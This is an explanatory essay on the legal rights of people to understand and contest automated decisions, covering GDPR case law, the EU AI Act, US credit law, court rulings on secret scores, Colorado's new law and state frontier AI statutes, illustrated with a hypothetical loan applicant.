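People accused of welfare fraud often turn to social counsellors. In *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (Schmude, Pahr and colleagues, 2026), counsellors helped design an interface for understanding and contesting the decisions of a welfare fraud detection system. They most wanted information about the procedure and a way to explore the model's predictions interactively. They also wanted explanations to be short, easy to understand and sensitive to how a client might feel on reading them. The explanations helped counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk to clients, but human intervention remained crucial.

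Lang's case shows why the counsellors' priorities make sense. She can contest the debt figure without understanding the model if she knows that she has 30 days and must send a bank statement, but even a perfect understanding of the model won't let her contest it if she misses the deadline. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that the interface that explains a decision could also show people which further evidence would help, what the deadlines are and how to start an appeal.

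### When explanations discourage appeals

The same paper warns that an agency could design explanations to discourage people from appealing, and notes that human officials can do this too. An experiment in Britain suggests that even an ordinary explanation has some of this effect. According to a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, researchers in Dublin asked 859 adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

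| | Intention to appeal |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 5.26 |
| Explanation of how the AI worked | 4.46 |
| Explanation of how it reached its recommendation | 4.33 |

Participants' confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to people feeling that the court respected them.

A drop in appeals would help a court that makes few mistakes, since it would face fewer pointless ones. But the participants were imagining a ruling, and the reported results don't distinguish between appeals that deserved to succeed and those that didn't. An explanation that discourages both equally would leave some wrong decisions standing. Fewer appeals also don't show that people understood the decision. A supplier that judges its explanations by counting complaints could therefore end up choosing the ones that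 best discourage people from looking for errors.

### Notice, time, help and power

A good procedure can make up for some of this. From what these researchers recommend, Lang's might look as follows:

1. The lender tells her that a model refused her, which figures it used, and how and by when she can challenge the decision.
2. She checks the figures, with an adviser if she wants one, and finds out what the model would have decided with the correct ones.
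3. She sends proof of any errors, along with other evidence that she would repay.
4. A person who knows the reasons for the refusal reviews her case and can grant the loan.
5. The lender gives her its reasons if it refuses again, and corrects its records either way.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so a failure at any step can defeat the challenge. Suppose 100 people have good grounds to challenge a refusal, and each has an 80% chance of getting each of five things: proper notice, enough time, help, a usable explanation, and a reviewer with the power to change the result. If these chances are independent, about 33 of the 100 get all five (0.8⁵). Guaranteeing everyone a usable explanation would raise the number to about 41, and so would guaranteeing any one of the other four. If no reviewer has the power to change a decision, the number is zero however good the explanations are.

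The dispute over Idaho's care budgets shows how much procedure can matter. The state claimed that its formula was a trade secret, which kept the plaintiffs from examining it, so they argued instead that they had never had a meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. The argument succeeded, and in 2017 they secured a court-ordered replacement for the system. But Pi and colleagues report that the state had still not fully implemented the replacement fourteen years after the dispute began.

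According to work by Veluwenkamp and Buijsman that Diakopoulos cites, a reviewer needs access to the reasons behind a decision and the authority to act on them. A lender could easily provide a reviewer who has neither. A reviewer who can only rerun the model on the figures in Lang's file will get −1.3 again.

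## What does European law require, and who does the checking?

Two laws govern what Lang's European lender has to tell her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over data about them, including the right to contest some automated decisions. The AI Act, which takes effect in stages, sets duties for companies that build or use AI systems. Both require explanations, but Lang mostly depends on a court or regulator to find out whether an explanation is true.

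### The data protection articles

The GDPR places its duties on the *controller*, the organisation that decides how to use the data, which in Lang's case is the lender.

- *Articles 13 and 14* deal with notices. A controller that collects data from a person, or obtains it elsewhere, must tell her if it makes fully automated decisions. If it does, it must give her "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the consequences for her.
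- *Article 15* lets her request the same information later, along with a copy of her data.
- *Article 22* gives her the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects, such as an automatic refusal of credit. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or that she has explicitly agreed to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still have a human intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision.

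The copy of her data may help Lang more than any information about the model's logic. If a clerk mistyped her debts, she can see the mistake and have the lender correct it. Article 22 also lets her bring up savings that the model never considered. European data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that whoever reviews a decision must have the authority and the ability to change it, so a reviewer who can only rerun the formula doesn't qualify.

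None of these articles contains the word "explanation", which appears only in recital 71. The recital is part of the GDPR's preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but isn't binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued that the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The notices under Articles 13 and 14 go out before any decision, so they can only describe how a system works in general, and Article 15 uses the same wording. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it, and that people can't contest a decision they don't understand.

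### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case that began in Vienna. A woman called CK in the court papers wanted a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B) had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

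CK asked how D&B had reached this result, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered it to tell her. D&B went to court, claiming that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more. It had already sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. But the score showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment that she couldn't afford €10 a month.

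In October 2019, an Austrian federal court found that D&B had broken Article 15. The judgment was final, and the City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing it. The city decided that D&B had done enough, even though D&B had told CK nothing more since the judgment. CK sued again. The Vienna Administrative Court had to work out what D&B had to tell her, and in February 2022 it asked the CJEU for guidance.

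Article 22 covers decisions, and a credit agency can argue that it only calculates a score and leaves the decision to its customer. The customer, meanwhile, may be unable to explain a score it didn't calculate. The CJEU closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024), an advocate general's advisory opinion to the court, summarises the ruling as holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. So if Lang's lender bought its scores from an agency and almost always followed them, the agency would owe her an explanation even if a clerk had signed the refusal.

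### What checking would take

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who concluded that D&B would have to give CK at least the following:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the formula that produced the score
- the value the formula had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different facts count the same (an agency might, for example, treat everyone aged 25 to 34 alike)

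CK would also need a way to check that this information was accurate, so the expert wanted D&B to list scores that it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after her own. Richard de la Tour adds that the list was to cover at least 25 comparable cases and that D&B was not to anonymise them.

To see why Lang might need other people's scores, suppose her lender sent her a false formula:

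s = 0.2 + 0.05 × income − 7 × debt ratio

With Lang's income of €40,000 and debt ratio of 0.5, the formula she was sent gives 0.2 + 2 − 3.5 = −1.3, which is her actual score. She could redo the sum and find nothing wrong. But the lender uses s = −1 + 0.05 × income − 3 × debt ratio − 0.8 × late payments, and the false formula leaves out the last term. Now take another applicant with the same income, one late payment and a debt ratio of 0.3. The false formula gives him 0.2 + 2 − 2.1 = 0.1, which is enough for a loan, and the real one gives him −1 + 2 − 0.9 − 0.8 = −0.7. If Lang knew the lender had refused him, she would know it had sent her the wrong formula.

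One well-chosen comparison can show that a formula is false, and a formula that fits 25 varied cases is probably close to the real one. But these comparisons use other people's financial records, which the GDPR also protects.

### What the court decided

In February 2025, more than five years after CK had won in Austria, the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision was made and of its result. The judges based this on the article's purpose. People can't fully use their right to contest automated decisions if they don't understand the reasons for them.

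The controller must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to a person's data in a way that lets the person tell which of their data it used. The complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse the controller from this duty. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. D&B also had to explain why its real assessment of CK differed from the score it had sent her.

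These requirements forbid some of the tricks Lang's lender could otherwise use, such as choosing a comparison group that keeps her late payment out of the letter. The lender used the late payment, so omitting it would break the rule that Lang must be able to tell which data the lender used.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, in which D&B tells CK how much the result would have changed with different data. Wachter and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017. Under her lender's real formula, Lang would have got the loan with an income above €66,000 (at the same debt ratio) or with debts below about €2,700 (at the same income). The lender could tell her either of these facts, and she could understand it but would have no way to check it.

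The ruling allows a lender to publish a simple formula, since the judges objected only to sending a complex one on its own. With a few lines of instructions, Lang could work through her lender's formula herself. But the lender doesn't have to send it, and Richard de la Tour thought the GDPR doesn't oblige controllers to disclose algorithms, because people without technical training can't understand them. That is a weak reason for withholding a formula from someone who has an adviser. Lang could read the short letter, and her adviser could use the formula to check it.

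### Dividing the work between two evaluators

Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide in advance whether people get access. If a controller believes that the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

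In effect, this gives an explanation two evaluators. The affected person judges whether she can understand it, and an official body with access to the protected material can judge whether it is true. This division resembles the one Merry and colleagues make between a claim and the evidence for it. The arrangement also lets a court look at 25 other people's scores without showing them to CK.

But the ruling doesn't clearly give anyone the job of checking. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority or court should verify that the controller's information was accurate. The CJEU answered that the authority or court must balance the interests to decide how much access the person gets. A judge could do that, and decide that D&B's formula deserves secrecy, without testing whether it produced CK's score. Richard de la Tour had wanted the person herself to be able to verify the information, including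 whether the stated method led to the result. The CJEU didn't include this in its answer. Still, it required an account of the procedure "actually applied", and a court can't enforce that requirement without some way of detecting a false account.

An authority or court also sees protected material only if the controller says that it owes the person something it wants to keep secret. Lang's lender could send her a short counterfactual, maintain that this is all it owes her, and never mention its formula. She could complain to the data protection authority, which can demand whatever information it needs, but she would first have to suspect that something was wrong. CK was suspicious because the explanation she received contradicted the refusal. A false explanation consistent with the refusal would not have given her that reason for suspicion.

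The ruling also leaves open how accurate an explanation has to be and which counterfactual a controller should give when several are true. Lang's lender could give two, and a model with hundreds of features would have many more. If an explanation is based on a circuit inside a neural network, competent analysts may disagree about what the circuit is.

### The Uber fine

Regulators can also punish a company for making automated decisions at all. In October 2026, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, reported one such fine in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and had permanently closed accounts if low ratings persisted. Drivers couldn't earn money through Uber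 while their accounts were blocked.

The authority fined Uber €824,990,000 because it ruled that the company had broken the ban in Article 22 on fully automated decisions and had given drivers less information about those decisions than Article 13 requires. Uber has since stopped the violations. It has appealed against the fine, and the courts have not yet given a final ruling.

The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers, which the Ligue des droits de l'Homme (LDH), a human rights organisation, submitted to the French authority. The Dutch authority took over because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Several of the experts interviewed by Schmude and colleagues preferred collective challenges like this one to individual ones. However, the incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, so a driver who lost his account in 2018 waited about eight years for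 a decision that may still be overturned on appeal.

The authority objected that Uber had left humans out of the decisions and told drivers too little about those decisions. It could establish both without testing an explanation against a model, so the case doesn't help much in determining what makes an explanation accurate.

### What the AI Act asks for each audience

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions leave out many decisions in which a person has the final say. The AI Act covers those decisions too. It distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Lang's lender is both if it built its own model.

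The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring that denies people loans as an example. A formula as simple as the one Lang's lender uses may not count as an AI system, so suppose the lender has moved to a larger model. The Act requires different information for different people.

| Audience | Provision | What they should get |
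|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Article 13 | Instructions covering the system's accuracy and limits, and how to interpret its output |
| Human overseers, such as a loan officer | Article 14 | The means to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
| Authorities | Article 11 and Annex IV | Technical documentation on the system's general logic, main design choices, data and tests |
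| Affected persons | Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements |

Articles 13 and 14 are meant for the professionals who deploy and oversee a system. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so a provider can comply without building an inherently interpretable model. Under Article 14, overseers should stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system. This is sensible, since explanations increased that tendency in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

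Only Article 86 gives Lang a right to an explanation. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers from agentliability-eu.pages.dev, points out that the deployer has to answer her request, and the provider only has to supply the deployer with the information it needs. The right also applies when a human based the decision on the system's output. If the lender rents a language model and receives only a summary of the model's reasoning, it may have little to pass on.

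The duty is also hard to reconcile with one of the European Commission's own reasons for the Act, which is that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. A lender that deploys such a system could truthfully say that the system gave an applicant a low score and that the lender refuses people with low scores. This describes the system's role, but the courts would have to decide whether it also covers the "main elements of the decision".

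### Who checks the documentation

The supplier of a credit scoring system assesses for itself whether the system meets the requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), which the EU adopted in July 2026 to amend the Act, notes that among the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, only biometric systems currently involve outside assessors. So no outside assessor has to read a credit scoring system's technical documentation before lenders use the system to refuse applicants.

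National authorities, normally the financial regulator in the case of a bank, can ask for the documentation later. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can obtain it through them. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can order companies to explain the systems it supervises directly and give it access to them. It can also appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers are close to those Casper and colleagues want auditors to have, but Lang can't use them herself and depends on an authority deciding to investigate her lender.

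The amendments also affect how the auditor can find out whether the lender's decisions track ethnicity. Testing this properly requires data on applicants' ethnicity, which the GDPR protects especially strictly. The amendments allow more companies to process such data, as an exception, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Among other conditions, the company must not give any other party access to the data and must delete it once the bias is corrected. These conditions protect applicants' privacy, but they also seem to mean that the lender has to run the test itself. An outside auditor would then have to rely on the lender's result or submit invented applications.

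### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed them because technical standards weren't ready and countries had been slow to set up the authorities responsible. The new dates are:

- *2 December 2027* for the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring
- *2 August 2028* for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules

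These dates cover Articles 13 and 14 and the technical documentation. Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the amendments don't change or postpone it. The Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 therefore still seems to apply to Article 86, so on paper Lang already has the right to an explanation.

She probably can't rely on Article 86 yet. It covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but lawmakers postponed the rule that classifies those systems as high-risk. Lang could reply that lawmakers postponed three named sections of the Act and could easily have added Article 86 if they had wanted to.

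A second obstacle, harder for Lang to get around, is that the Act exempts high-risk systems already in use when the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) Read literally, this exemption covers every credit scoring system in use today, and it extends to Article 86. A lender that introduces a model before 2 December 2027 and never significantly changes its design might never owe anyone an explanation under the Act. The GDPR would still apply, so for now Lang should base her request on its Article 15.

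The delay has critics on both sides. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that lawmakers postponed this problem instead of fixing it.

### Plans to change Article 22

In November 2025, the European Commission separately proposed changing the GDPR to let companies use the contract exception in Article 22 even where a human could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, warns that automated decisions could then become the default in areas such as credit and employment, and that human intervention could become a formality.

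The proposal would also let controllers refuse or charge for some requests for personal data, for example when the person wants the data for purposes other than data protection. This could matter more to Lang than the change to Article 22. She wants her file because she wants a loan, and the lender might call that an abuse of her rights. According to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*, the EU's data protection bodies said that using the right of access for another purpose should not automatically count as abuse. They also asked for the changes on automated decisions to be made clearer.

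As of early December 2026, the EU has not adopted any change to Article 22. An early draft of the national governments' position appeared to drop the Commission's version, and EDRi welcomed this (*Assessment of the first draft*, 2026). The governments agreed on a final position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Rudl expects that in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Opponents are still campaigning against the package. One of them, LDH, which submitted the Uber drivers' complaints, published a coalition's appeal to lawmakers in November (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

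### Can a supplier comply without helping anyone?

Some critics think that better explanation duties would still not solve the problem. In 2017 Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation was probably not the remedy people needed, because few people have the time or expertise to use it. Bordt and colleagues concluded that post-hoc explanation methods are unsuitable for achieving the law's aims. In Nahar and colleagues' second experiment, the developers mostly complied on paper without helping nurses or patients, which shows that explanations can fail to serve those aims even when nobody is trying to mislead.

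How far this criticism applies to Lang depends on what went wrong. Suppose her lender sends the following letter, which would arguably satisfy the CJEU:

> An automated system refused your application. It used your income (€40,000), your debts (€20,000) and your payment record (one late payment). It estimated your chance of repaying at 21%, and we require more than 50%. You would have received the loan if your income had been above €66,000, with the same debt ratio and payment record.

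If Lang owes only €2,000, this letter is very useful, because it shows her the wrong figure and she can prove the right one. If the formula used hundreds of inputs, a concise letter might leave most of them out. And if errors in the lender's old loan records made its formula penalise late payments too heavily, Lang could confirm every figure about herself and still not know that the formula was wrong.

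## What does American law require?

The United States has no general right to an explanation like the one the CJEU found in the GDPR. What a supplier must explain depends on the kind of decision, the state, and whether the supplier is a public body. Lending has one of the oldest and clearest rules, so Lang's first lender, which is American, must explain more to her than an employer or a landlord would have to in most states.

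### Specific reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. Under Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It must give its reasons then or tell her that she can request them. The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. The lender cannot simply tell Lang that she fell short of its minimum score or didn't meet its internal standards.

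The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the lender must name the factors it actually used, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan. It suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without adding "too short". A lawful letter to Lang could therefore give her two reasons, "income" and "late payments", with no weights, threshold or counterfactual.

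A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, gives Lang further rights, none of which require anyone to understand the lender's model. If the lender relied on a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used. Lang can then get a free copy of the report and dispute the late payment that isn't hers, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate.

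She can also sue under ECOA for her losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a lawsuit, her lawyers could demand documents about the model, which she can't do by writing to the lender.

### How a lender picks the reasons

The commentary accepts two ways of choosing reasons from a credit score, along with any other method that gives substantially similar results. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed.

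Suppose Lang's lender uses the simple scorecard, on which everyone starts with 50 points. Lang has 56 and needs 60. The table gives invented averages for both groups.

| | Lang's points | All applicants | Lang's shortfall | Applicants who just passed | Lang's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 38 | 50 | 12 | 40 | 2 |
| Debt | −20 | −15 | 5 | −22 | none (2 ahead) |
| Late payments | −12 | −3 | 9 | −6 | 6 |
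| Total score | 56 | 82 | 26 | 62 | 6 |

The main reason is her income under the first method and her late payments under the second, which doesn't count her debts as a reason. Both letters would be lawful, but the second is more useful to her, because she would have passed with one late payment instead of two. Shanklin and colleagues prefer the second method. Regulation B permits it but doesn't require it, so the lender keeps some of the freedom that Bordt and colleagues warned about.

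A scorecard gives each factor its own points. A lender that uses a complex model instead needs a post-hoc method, such as Shapley values, to divide the score among the features, and then translates the features that count most against the applicant into phrases for the letter. When the effect of one feature depends on another, different methods can produce different lists of features, and it isn't obvious what "substantially similar" would mean.

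### Federal guidance on complex models

Some models are so complex that a lender can't accurately identify the reasons for its decisions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces ECOA against many lenders, told lenders in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that they still had to give specific reasons. In a footnote on faithfulness, the agency wrote that lenders that rely on post-hoc explanations must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. If applied strictly, the footnote would have ruled out some models.

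Under the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2024), lenders may not tick the nearest item on Regulation B's checklist of sample reasons if it doesn't accurately describe why they refused someone.

In May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular along with 66 other guidance documents. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that no one should rely on guidance that goes beyond the law, and that it should reissue lawful guidance only where necessary to reduce compliance burdens.

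The withdrawal didn't change ECOA or Regulation B. Neither contains an exception for complex models, so a lender that can't identify its reasons still can't write a lawful letter. The withdrawal removed the agency's public statement that it read the law this way, along with its warning about validating post-hoc explanations. A lender that sends plausible but unfaithful reasons is breaking the same rule as before, but it has less cause to expect a federal regulator to check.

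### Two secret scores in court

People judged by a public body can also appeal to the Constitution, which forbids the government from taking liberty or property without due process of law. Two courts reached different conclusions about what this requires when the government relies on a secret formula.

In 2013 Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk for reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, treated its method of weighing the answers as a trade secret, so neither Loomis nor the judge knew how COMPAS had calculated the scores.

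In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he had a right to be sentenced on accurate information and couldn't tell whether his COMPAS scores were accurate. The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. The scores were based on his own answers and his public criminal record, and he could check both. The sentencing judge also had other reasons for the sentence and said he would have imposed the same one without COMPAS.

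The court did limit how the scores may be used. Judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports containing the scores must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk, and that the scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals.

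A judge who reads these warnings learns that the score may be wrong, but not whether it is wrong about the defendant or how much to discount it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the outcome but wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem in the case.

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) concerned a school district that rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results improved and wanted to dismiss those with low ratings. The district measured the improvement with EVAAS, a statistical system whose equations and code the software company SAS kept secret. The district couldn't verify the scores itself and conceded that teachers couldn't either.

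The federal court rejected the teachers' other constitutional arguments but let their claim about fair procedure go to trial. The judge reasoned that anything from a data-entry mistake to a bug in the code could make a score wrong, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. The judge relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers had lost their jobs over drug tests that nobody could repeat because the laboratory had destroyed the samples. Correcting a score was also impractical, since the district would have had to rerun the analysis for every teacher, which might have changed other teachers' scores.

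The judge wrote that if secret scores are incompatible with due process, the remedy is for the public agency to stop using them for such decisions, and the company can keep its secrets. He did not order SAS to reveal its formula. This remedy answers the usual trade-secret objection well because it puts the burden of secrecy on the agency that chose the product.

The courts disagreed about what a person must be able to verify. The Wisconsin court found it enough that Loomis could check the inputs, though this would not reveal a bug in the code. The Houston judge also wanted teachers to be able to check the calculation.

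Differences between the cases also make them easier to reconcile. The Wisconsin judge had other grounds for the sentence, while a low EVAAS score could itself be grounds for dismissing a teacher. The Houston ruling only allowed a claim to proceed and did not decide whether the district had violated the Constitution.

The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the Wisconsin ruling stands. That year a Kansas appeals court ruled for a defendant who had seen only a summary of his risk assessment, so he couldn't even check his recorded answers. Houston's school district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores as long as the teachers couldn't verify the scores. Other courts don't have to follow the Houston ruling, though lawyers challenging government algorithms can cite its reasoning.

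The digital rights organisation EFF wants a stricter standard than either court set. Its *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) argues that systems supporting consequential government decisions must be interpretable, explainable and auditable, and that many of the most popular AI architectures are not. Lang can't use any of this against her lender, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds governments, not private companies.

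### Colorado's new law

Colorado has gone further than most states in regulating private companies' decisions. It passed a broad AI act in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the Colorado General Assembly replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes the new law as narrower and notes that California's rules on automated decisions start the same day.

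The Colorado law covers lending, jobs, housing, education, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies when a system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The company that uses the system must then send a refused person three things within 30 days:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it
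- instructions for finding out more, including the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of her rights to correct wrong data and to have a human review the decision

The right to human review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to change the decision, must consider the available relevant evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must have enough information to understand the main factors behind the output, but does not need the weights or source code. People can correct facts about themselves but not predictions or scores.

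Unlike the 2024 act, the new law doesn't expressly require companies to state the principal reasons for a refusal. The attorney general, who must write the detailed rules, restored that requirement in a draft of those rules.

### Reasons and human review in the draft rules

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require companies to give specific and accurate reasons. "Credit score and length of employment" would be enough, but "internal standards" would not. A company that relied on a score would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it, and one that relied on an inference, such as a guess about someone's social class based on her address, would have to say so.

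Under the draft, a company would also break the law if it couldn't accurately explain the principal reasons for its system's influence on a refusal. The law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers couldn't use a hiring tool in Colorado if its vendor couldn't supply the reasons behind each output. The rule came close to requiring an interpretable model, but a company could still try to comply with a post-hoc explanation, and the draft set no test for the explanation's accuracy.

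Under the draft's provisions on human review, the reviewer could fix a system that had malfunctioned and run it again, but would probably have to consider new evidence if the system had lacked important information. Lang could therefore submit evidence for overruling the decision, such as her savings. If she corrected a wrong figure, the lender would have to redo the decision with the right one. If the lender had got the figure from someone else and had no documents to support it, her word that it was wrong would be enough.

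A review might involve very little. In one of the draft's examples, a shop refuses a customer a store credit card, and she asks for a human review. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that her credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal without looking at the underlying evidence. If Lang wrote only that the refusal was unfair, she might get a review like that, and the model would again estimate her chance of repaying at 64%. To get a better review, she would have to say what the model got wrong or left out, so her right to a review depends partly on how good the lender's explanation was.

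### Objections to the rules

Most of the business objections concerned a revised draft published in October. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby.

- *Disclosing scores.* The Chamber wanted companies to disclose the kinds of data behind a score but not the score itself, which people could use to reverse-engineer a model.
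- *Naming sources.* Companies would have to name every data broker, court or employer that supplied data, including sources further up the chain. The Chamber said that this was unworkable and that categories should be enough.
- *Presuming influence.* The draft presumed that a system had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed its output and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber replied that a careful reviewer and an accurate system will often agree independently.
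- *Timing.* The Chamber asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations.

The objection about scores has some merit for a formula as simple as the one Lang's European lender uses, but a model with thousands of weights would be much harder to copy this way. The proposal to name only categories, such as "consumer reporting agencies", would hurt applicants more, because Lang needs to know which agency reported a late payment to dispute it with that agency.

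The Chamber was right about the presumption. If a reviewer and a system each independently refuse 80% of applicants, they will both refuse 64% of them (0.8 × 0.8), even if the reviewer never looks at the system's output. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the text that the attorney general adopted on 19 November. Under that text, the presumption arises when the company reviews a score or ranking before or during the decision. The company can rebut it with evidence that the decision-maker had the time, expertise and authority to examine other substantial information and did so.

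CCIA (2026), a technology industry association, warned that a broad reading of the law would make companies send so many notices about routine matters, such as shift assignments, that they would have less time for people who had lost a job. Banks and technology companies also complained of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

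By contrast, the privacy organisation EPIC and two consumer and children's groups urged the attorney general to strengthen the rules. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment that Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, filed about the reasons given for decisions. An applicant who learns only that an employer considered "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate. If she learns that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can dispute the record, the requirement or how it was applied. The same criticism applies to Regulation B, under which "length of employment" is a sufficient reason.

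### Who enforces the Colorado law

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and refused applicants get no new right to sue. Until a provision expires in 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action. Legislators set aside $46,190 to implement the law in its first year, assuming the department would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is enough to follow up complaints but not to routinely test whether companies' explanations match their models.

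Even that enforcement is on hold. The AI company xAI sued over the 2024 act in April 2026, and the state then suspended enforcement, Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. According to Staney, a court order keeps it suspended until two weeks after the judge rules. The rules were adopted but not yet final in early December.

If Lang lives in Colorado, her lender can combine the state notice with the federal one. The state law would add a human review and the chance to see what data the model used. She would still need ECOA to sue the lender over its reasons.

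### Auditors for the largest AI developers

The companies that build the most powerful AI models face different rules, because lawmakers worry about disasters rather than individual refusals. No individual has a decision to contest, so any outside evaluator is an auditor or an official.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They may redact trade secrets but must describe what kind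 of information they removed and why.

SB 53 doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, but it forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The state's attorney general can therefore check the claims in a developer's published framework against the developer's conduct.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires safety frameworks from developers with revenue above $500 million. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of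 large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

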